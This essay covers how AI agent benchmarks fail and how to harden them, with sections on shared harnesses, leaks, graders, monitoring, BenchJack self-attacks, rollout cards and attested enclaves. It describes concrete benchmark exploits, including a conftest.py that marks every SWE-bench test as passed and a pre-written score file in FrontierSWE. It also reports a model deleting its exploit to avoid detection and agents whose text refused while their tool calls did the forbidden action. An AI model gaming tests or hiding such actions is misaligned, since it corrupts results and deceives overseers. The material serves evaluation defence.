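Suppose a developer relies on three evaluations. Each has a 5% risk of a serious fault of its own, such as a bad set of items, and all three run through one harness, which also has a 5% risk. With p as the risk of each evaluation and h as the risk of the harness, the chance that all three fail together is

h + (1 − h)p³ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05³ ≈ 5.0%

Nearly all of this risk comes from the harness. If each evaluation has its own harness with the same 5% risk, each evaluation has a 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is then 0.0975³, or about 0.09%.

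| Harnesses | A given evaluation fails | At least one fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all three evaluations | 9.75% | 18.5% | 5.0% |
| One for two evaluations, another for the third | 9.75% | 22.6% | 0.5% |
| Three | 9.75% | 26.5% | 0.09% |
| Three, each with a 10% risk | 14.5% | 37.5% | 0.3% |

Running three evaluations on separate harnesses instead of a shared one makes it less likely that all three fail at once, although each evaluation is no more reliable if every harness carries the same risk. This helps a claim that any one of the three results could support by itself. A claim that needs all three results is slightly worse off, because more parts can fail. A developer can see which case applies if they have written down the claim's support sets, the combinations of results that would each be enough to support it.

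Moving one of the three evaluations to a second harness cuts the risk of total failure to about a tenth of what it was, so it is a good first step for a safety finding that rests on several tests. The extra harnesses don't have to be very reliable. With three separate harnesses, each would need a failure risk of about a third before the chance of total failure rose back to 5%.

These figures assume that the harnesses fail independently, but separately written programs are less independent than they look. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs considerably more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Reliability engineers use the term "beta factor" for the share of a part's faults that have a common cause. If it is 10% for the three harnesses,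 all three evaluations fail together about 0.6% of the time, which is six times the figure for independent harnesses. The common cause could be one model that writes all the harnesses, or a tester like Irregular that builds environments for several developers.

The main drawback of separate harnesses is that their scores are hard to compare. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reports that LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on MMLU under one harness and 48.8 under another, because the two used different prompts and extracted the answers differently. (This is Ziyuan Liu, not the Liu who audited HAL.) If a leaderboard let each company use its own harness, readers could not tell a 10-point lead from a difference in prompts. Agent tests have the same problem. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, took part in a joint exercise on agent testing that focused on methods instead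 of scores, because "small methodological changes" had greatly affected the outcome of earlier exercises.

It seems sensible to keep one harness for rankings and use a second as a check. Comparing single verdicts from the two on a sample of tasks is not very informative, though. Liu reports from earlier work on coding agents that switching harnesses changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same setup. A second program that regrades stored trajectories avoids this run-to-run noise, because the agent's actions stay the same.

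### Held-out and refreshed items

Test designers limit the damage from leaked items by keeping other items private. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes puzzle benchmarks, divides its tasks into public, semi-private and private sets. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which means sending those tasks to the companies' servers. It keeps the private set for competition entries that run without internet access. A leak of the semi-private tasks would therefore cast doubt on the commercial models' scores but not on the competition scores.

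SWE-Bench Pro also has three parts. Scale AI released 731 tasks and kept back 858 from other public projects and 276 from the private code of start-ups. A model may still have seen the real repairs for the 858 tasks in training, because the projects they come from are public. The 276 tasks from private code are much better protected against memorisation.

Who has access to the items also matters. In early 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI, which had funded Epoch's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch arranged a held-out set for which OpenAI would not receive the solutions. Outsiders can use such a set to check whether access to the other solutions affected scores, since a model that had learned from them should do worse on the held-out problems.

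That comparison needs many items to detect a leak reliably. Suppose a benchmark has 250 open items and 50 held-out ones, and a model's true score is about 40%. The difference between its scores on the two sets has a standard error of about 7.6 points. If a leak added 10 points to the open score, an ordinary 5% significance test would detect it only about a quarter of the time. A small gap between the open and held-out scores is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked.

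A held-out set also gives no protection if the fault lies outside the test questions. A broken grader will mark both the main and held-out sets wrongly, and an environment that contains the answers to one will usually contain the answers to the other. Similar scores on the two sets can then be falsely reassuring.

Evaluators can also replace items regularly. If they replace a quarter of the items every three months, a complete leak affects 75% of the items after three months, 50% after six and none after a year, even if nobody notices it. A leaked item can cast doubt only on results from the time it was in use.

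New items may be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes it difficult to compare this year's models with last year's. Keeping some items in every version helps evaluators compare them, but those items stay in use the longest and so are the most likely to leak. New items have also had less checking, so evaluators who refresh a test quickly may remove contamination but introduce errors in the answer key.

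### Second graders

A second grader, written by different people, can show where the first may be wrong. Masters and colleagues compared four graders on 5,064 stored answers to BrowseComp questions. The graders disagreed on 274 answers, or 5.4%, and their overall scores differed by up to 4.17 points. In 26 of the disagreements, a language-model judge had rejected an answer that matched the key exactly. A person can review the 274 disputed answers in a few days, much less time than reviewing all 5,064 would take.

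Two graders can disagree without either being faulty, because they may apply different rules. Masters and colleagues found that scores on TAU-bench differed by 16.9 points depending on whether the grader compared the final database or the sequence of actions. The choice also reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both rules are defensible, so evaluators have to decide which one the benchmark uses before they can call either verdict an error.

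Two graders can also agree and both be wrong, as when they share an incorrect answer key. The effort is probably best spent on agent tests, since Masters and colleagues found that alternative rules moved scores by only 0.6 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 1.0 on GPQA.

### Noticing a breach sooner

#### Marker strings and planted answers

A marker string like the one in EVMbench can help developers filter out a benchmark's files, and it can also help detect contamination. The string is a long random code, so if a model can complete it from the first half, the training data almost certainly included a file that contained it.

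A model that can't reproduce the string may still have seen the items. It may have read a copy without the string, such as a blog post that discusses one question, or read the files without memorising the string. Knowing the string is good evidence that a model was exposed to the benchmark, but poor evidence that the exposure changed its score, because the model may not have learned any answers.

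Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 that needs no marker. A model that has never seen a benchmark should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order of its items than to other orders. The tester compares the model's probability for the published order with its probabilities for 99 random orders. If the items could equally well have appeared in any order, an unexposed model has only a 1% chance of giving the published one the highest probability. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

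A planted wrong answer can catch an agent that uses a leak during the test. Suppose the correct answer to a task is 4,172, and the designers leave a file that looks like the answer key but contains 5,836. An agent that submits 5,836 has almost certainly read the file, and the designers can tell this even without logs. But a capable agent may read the file, work out that the number is wrong and submit the right answer, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the agent never looked.

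#### Checks before and during a run

Before each run, a short program can try actions that the environment should block, such as opening an outside website, reading the answer key, displaying a later commit or changing a test file, and stop the run if any attempt succeeds. This would probably have caught both the leaked commits in SWE-bench and the open internet connection in the cybersecurity tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic. It also shortens the period in which results are suspect, because each time the attempts all fail, that is evidence that the environment was sound on that date.

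*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* includes the Agent-Eval Checklist, a set of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. Several of them can become automatic checks. For example, the harness should confirm before grading that nobody has changed the grading scripts. It can do so with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that in practice changes whenever the file does.

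The checklist also recommends running a null agent, which gives only empty responses, on every task. By the checklist's standard, any task the null agent passes has a flaw. That rule is a little too strict for TAU-bench, where doing nothing is sometimes correct, but the designers should at least be able to explain each pass.

Monitoring during a run can find problems that no check anticipated, and it lets the tester stop an agent before it does harm. The same paper argues that monitoring isn't enough, because it works only once the cheating has begun, it adds a cost to every run, and research has found detectors unreliable. The paper also cites a case Anthropic reported in which a model deleted its exploit afterwards to avoid detection.

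A monitor can also miss violations by checking the wrong output. Masters and colleagues reanalysed the published records of GAP, a benchmark that checks whether agents refuse harmful requests. Of the 4,855 responses with safe text, 1,002 (20.6%) included a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of those the text visibly refused the request. A monitor that read only the text would have missed all 1,002 cases.

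Someone must also act on a warning. OpenAI's staff saw suspicious network activity about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the run continue. A rule that automatically pauses a run at the first unexpected outside connection would remove the need for staff to make that decision, but it would also cause some needless interruptions.

### Attacking one's own benchmark

The most thorough way to check a benchmark is to try to cheat on it. BenchJack, the auditing system from *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automates this with a coding agent. The agent maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, looks for flaws, and then writes a program that earns the highest score it can without solving any tasks. The program must start the benchmark in the official way and may use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

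In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. BenchJack's attacks achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, mainly by exploiting flaws that affected every task.

SWE-bench Verified runs an agent's repair and the tests in the same container, an isolated copy of the software. Before testing, the harness restores the official test files but leaves any new files in place. The testing program, PyTest, automatically loads a file called conftest.py if one exists, so an agent can change every result to "passed" by adding a conftest.py with nine lines of code.

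FrontierSWE, another coding benchmark, reads its score from a file that the agent can write to. If an agent puts a winning score there in advance and the grading program stops early because of an error, the harness reads the agent's score.

The researchers then had a second coding agent patch the benchmarks, and attacked them again. The patches stopped nearly all the original attacks, but new ones often worked just as well. Patching cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

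The four benchmarks were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of their tasks were still hackable, including none in WebArena or OSWorld. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original designs. For instance, the benchmarks that could be fixed kept the agent and the grader well separated. If both run in the same process, blocking one file name leaves the agent many other ways to interfere, so the designers have to move the grader out of that process.

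The experiment supports that conclusion well, but its figures are easy to misread. A hack rate near 100% shows that results were exposed, because a determined attacker could get a perfect score. It doesn't show that ordinary agents do so, or how many results were altered. The zeros are also weaker evidence of safety than they look, because Claude Code powered both the attacker and the repairer, and both may have missed an attack that another model or a person would find. A second attacker built on a different model would reduce this common-cause problem.

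After each round of repairs, designers should repeat the attack and regrade a set of solutions they know are correct, in case a repair has made the grader reject legitimate work.

### Records that make repair possible

HAL's faults went unnoticed partly because a score of 0.30 looks the same whether the grader ran on all the episodes or half of them. Liu proposes a few additions, most needing only a few lines of code, that would have exposed each fault.

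Leaderboards should publish the share of episodes that reached the grader. With an entry reading "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%", readers would have seen immediately that almost half the episodes were never graded. For costs, the harness should count each model call once. It should also publish the ratio of the cost summed over all logged records to this corrected total. A ratio of exactly 2 is an obvious sign of double counting.

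Liu also wants every logged action labelled as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's. An action's position in the log is not a reliable guide to who performed it, as Liu's first audit of the HAL records showed. Having the grader replay the correct solution in a separate copy of the environment would be safer still, because its actions would never enter the agent's record.

Each score should be labeled with the version of the grading code and task data that produced it. When maintainers regrade old trajectories, they should publish the changed verdict for each task affected. The regrading command should also stop with an error if too many replayed tool calls return different results from the original run. With a 5% limit, for example, the command would probably have rejected the four τ²-bench files whose scores collapsed.

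Liu wants each dataset to include a list of its known errors. That list should be machine-readable and identify the affected records and the rule for correcting them, so that a researcher's program could exclude or repair those records automatically.

These checks take little effort and would have caught real faults, so there is little reason not to adopt them. But Liu designed them after finding those faults, so they may miss others. For example, the graded share can be 100% even if the grader scored some answers incorrectly.

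#### Rollout cards

Masters and colleagues propose publishing a fuller record, called a "rollout card", with each result. A rollout is one complete run of an agent on a task. The card contains the task, the agent's actions, what the environment returned, the files produced, the timing and any failures. It also lists the rules used to turn the runs into a score. A "drops manifest" records what each rule left out, such as crashed runs or unused fields.

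A review of 50 widely used software projects for testing and training models found that none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. The most common practice was to drop failures without showing how many there were.

The way a score treats missing answers can change a comparison. Two coding scaffolds, SWE-agent and Agentless, both had published results on SWE-bench Verified with the same version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no repair for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for four. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing repairs count as failures and by 13.3 points if the score excludes them. With a rollout card, a reader could see both figures and choose between them.

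Researchers can also use the records to answer questions that nobody asked when the test ran. The reanalysis of GAP did this, and a search for a newly discovered leak would do the same.

Masters and colleagues acknowledge that rollout cards don't stop people from choosing a flattering metric or leaving out inconvenient runs. Liu adds that the record can be wrong. A card made from HAL's files would have preserved their mistake of attributing the grader's actions to the agent.

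*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a simpler label for published scores that shows whether the developer or an outsider reported a score, and whether anyone else reported it too. This helps readers spot scores that only the developer has reported. The label would be more useful if it also named the harness, because two reports from testers who used the same harness are weaker confirmation than they appear.

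### What signed results can prove

Version labels and logs are useful only if nobody has changed them. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for agent evaluations, still produces unsigned reports that anyone handling them could edit. Its developers plan to add hashes and digital signatures.

*Beyond F1* (2026), a benchmark for programs that scan AI models for security problems, already publishes hashes of its list of test files and its 510 reviewed verdicts, so a verdict altered later will no longer match its hash. It also keeps the scanners' raw outputs and calculates its results from these frozen files, so nobody enters the results by hand.

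A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since it was published, but it can't show that the published number came from running the test. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that existing tools for signing software have the same limitation. They link a program to the process that built it, but they don't link a reported accuracy to the computation that produced it.

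#### Trusted hardware

Some processors can fill that gap with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what is running inside, a procedure called remote attestation. The processor hashes the code and settings that the enclave started with, and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The signed report also includes a fresh value chosen by the outsider, so nobody can reuse an old report.

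Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used secure enclaves to run benchmarks. The developer sends an encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and data. Neither can see what the other sent. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log with a signed statement of the hashes of the model, code and data, so anyone can check that the score came from those files.

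Their prototype tested a small Llama model with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It ran on ordinary processors and needed a compressed version of the model.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

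By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which matches the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a graphics processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expected a graphics processor with enclave support to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested Nvidia's H200, a newer chip of this kind. The protection still slowed the model, but less so with larger batches and longer inputs. The result for larger batches is encouraging because evaluations usually involve many prompts at once.

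In August 2026, Google DeepMind reported a trial in which the evaluators could not see the weights of a commercial Gemini Flash-Lite model and Google could not see the test prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). OpenMined, the non-profit that supplied the software, identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, an auditing organisation, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own.

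The trial improves on a 2024 test by Anthropic and the UK institute, which used the old public model GPT-2 and public data, so neither side had a secret to protect. But the trial still used a small model that answered prompts. An agent that browses the web or attacks a server for hours is harder to test this way, because the enclave's guarantees don't cover machines outside it.

#### A signature on a wrong score

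Attestation can't show that the test code was correct. If HAL had run its airline tests in an enclave, the hardware would have signed the Generalist's score of 0.30, because HAL's code did produce that number. It would also have signed a perfect SWE-bench score from an agent that planted a conftest.py file, because an enclave protects the test from the computer's owner, not from an attack inside the test.

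Attested hashes are still useful after someone discovers such a fault. Every signed result made with the faulty grader carries that grader's hash, so an investigator can list the results that may be affected with one search. The list is complete if nobody published unsigned scores.

Attestable audits would make it harder to test one model and release another, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a server that runs public code on secret model weights. The server hashes the weights it has loaded and includes the hash in a signed report. A customer can then compare this hash with the one on the benchmark certificate without seeing the weights.

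A signed score may also be the best of many runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the best of 20 will be about 3.7 points above the average. Readers can detect this only if every run has to appear in the public log.

Everyone also has to trust the maker of the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' enclaves, so that readers can rely on whichever they trust. Each added enclave makes a false score easier to catch but also makes a leak more likely, because one weak enclave is enough to expose the model or the questions. Suppose three kinds of enclave each have an independent 5% chance of a serious weakness. The chance that all three are weak is about 0.01%, so a false score is very unlikely to get past a reader who checks all of them. But the chance that at least one is weak, and could leak the model or the questions, is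 about 14%.

### Secrecy against scrutiny

Secret items are harder to leak, but fewer people can find the mistakes in them. Suppose each reader has a 2% chance of noticing that an answer key is wrong. A group of five private reviewers would catch the error about 10% of the time, and a group of 200 outside users about 98% of the time. Outsiders could find wrong answer keys in MMLU and weak tests in SWE-bench because the questions and tests were public.

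Double-blind testing makes this problem worse in one respect, because it keeps the developer from checking the grading. The developer often has the strongest motive to catch a grader wrongly rejecting its model's answers. In the Gemini trial, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, so it would have had to trust the evaluators' grading.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to disclose enough for others to understand and trust the results. This does not require publishing a live test's questions. Evaluators can let a few outside reviewers inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, publish a random sample, or publish all of them once the test is retired.

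Delayed publication works better if the evaluators publish a hash of the items and answer key before the test. When they release the files later, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that they haven't changed. The evaluators should add random text to each short answer before hashing it. Otherwise, a developer could hash the options A, B, C and D and see which one matched.

The Evaluation Context Protocol plans to seal expected answers in a similar way and says this would make contamination detectable. That seems too strong, since a commitment shows only that nobody changed the answers, and someone may still have read them.

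When a test informs a safety decision, there is a good case for keeping its items secret and paying for more reviewers, since a leak could make the test useless for every later model. For a public leaderboard, where errors mostly mislead customers and researchers, it seems better to publish the items and replace them regularly. Many benchmarks could reasonably do both, with an open set for finding faults in the grader and a secret set for detecting memorisation.

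Publishing logs creates the same conflict. A full trajectory usually contains the question, and may contain the answer too. HAL encrypts its published logs, but the decryption script on its website uses one fixed passphrase. The encryption probably keeps the text out of most automatically collected training data, but anyone can still read the logs. Stronger protection might have prevented Liu's audit.

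Masters and colleagues allow redacted or restricted records, as long as the card states what is missing and why. But the lines most likely to reveal an answer are often the ones that show an agent copying it. If a publisher has to remove them from the public version, it should keep the originals and give investigators access. Otherwise, anyone who later suspects a leak can't check whether the agent used it.
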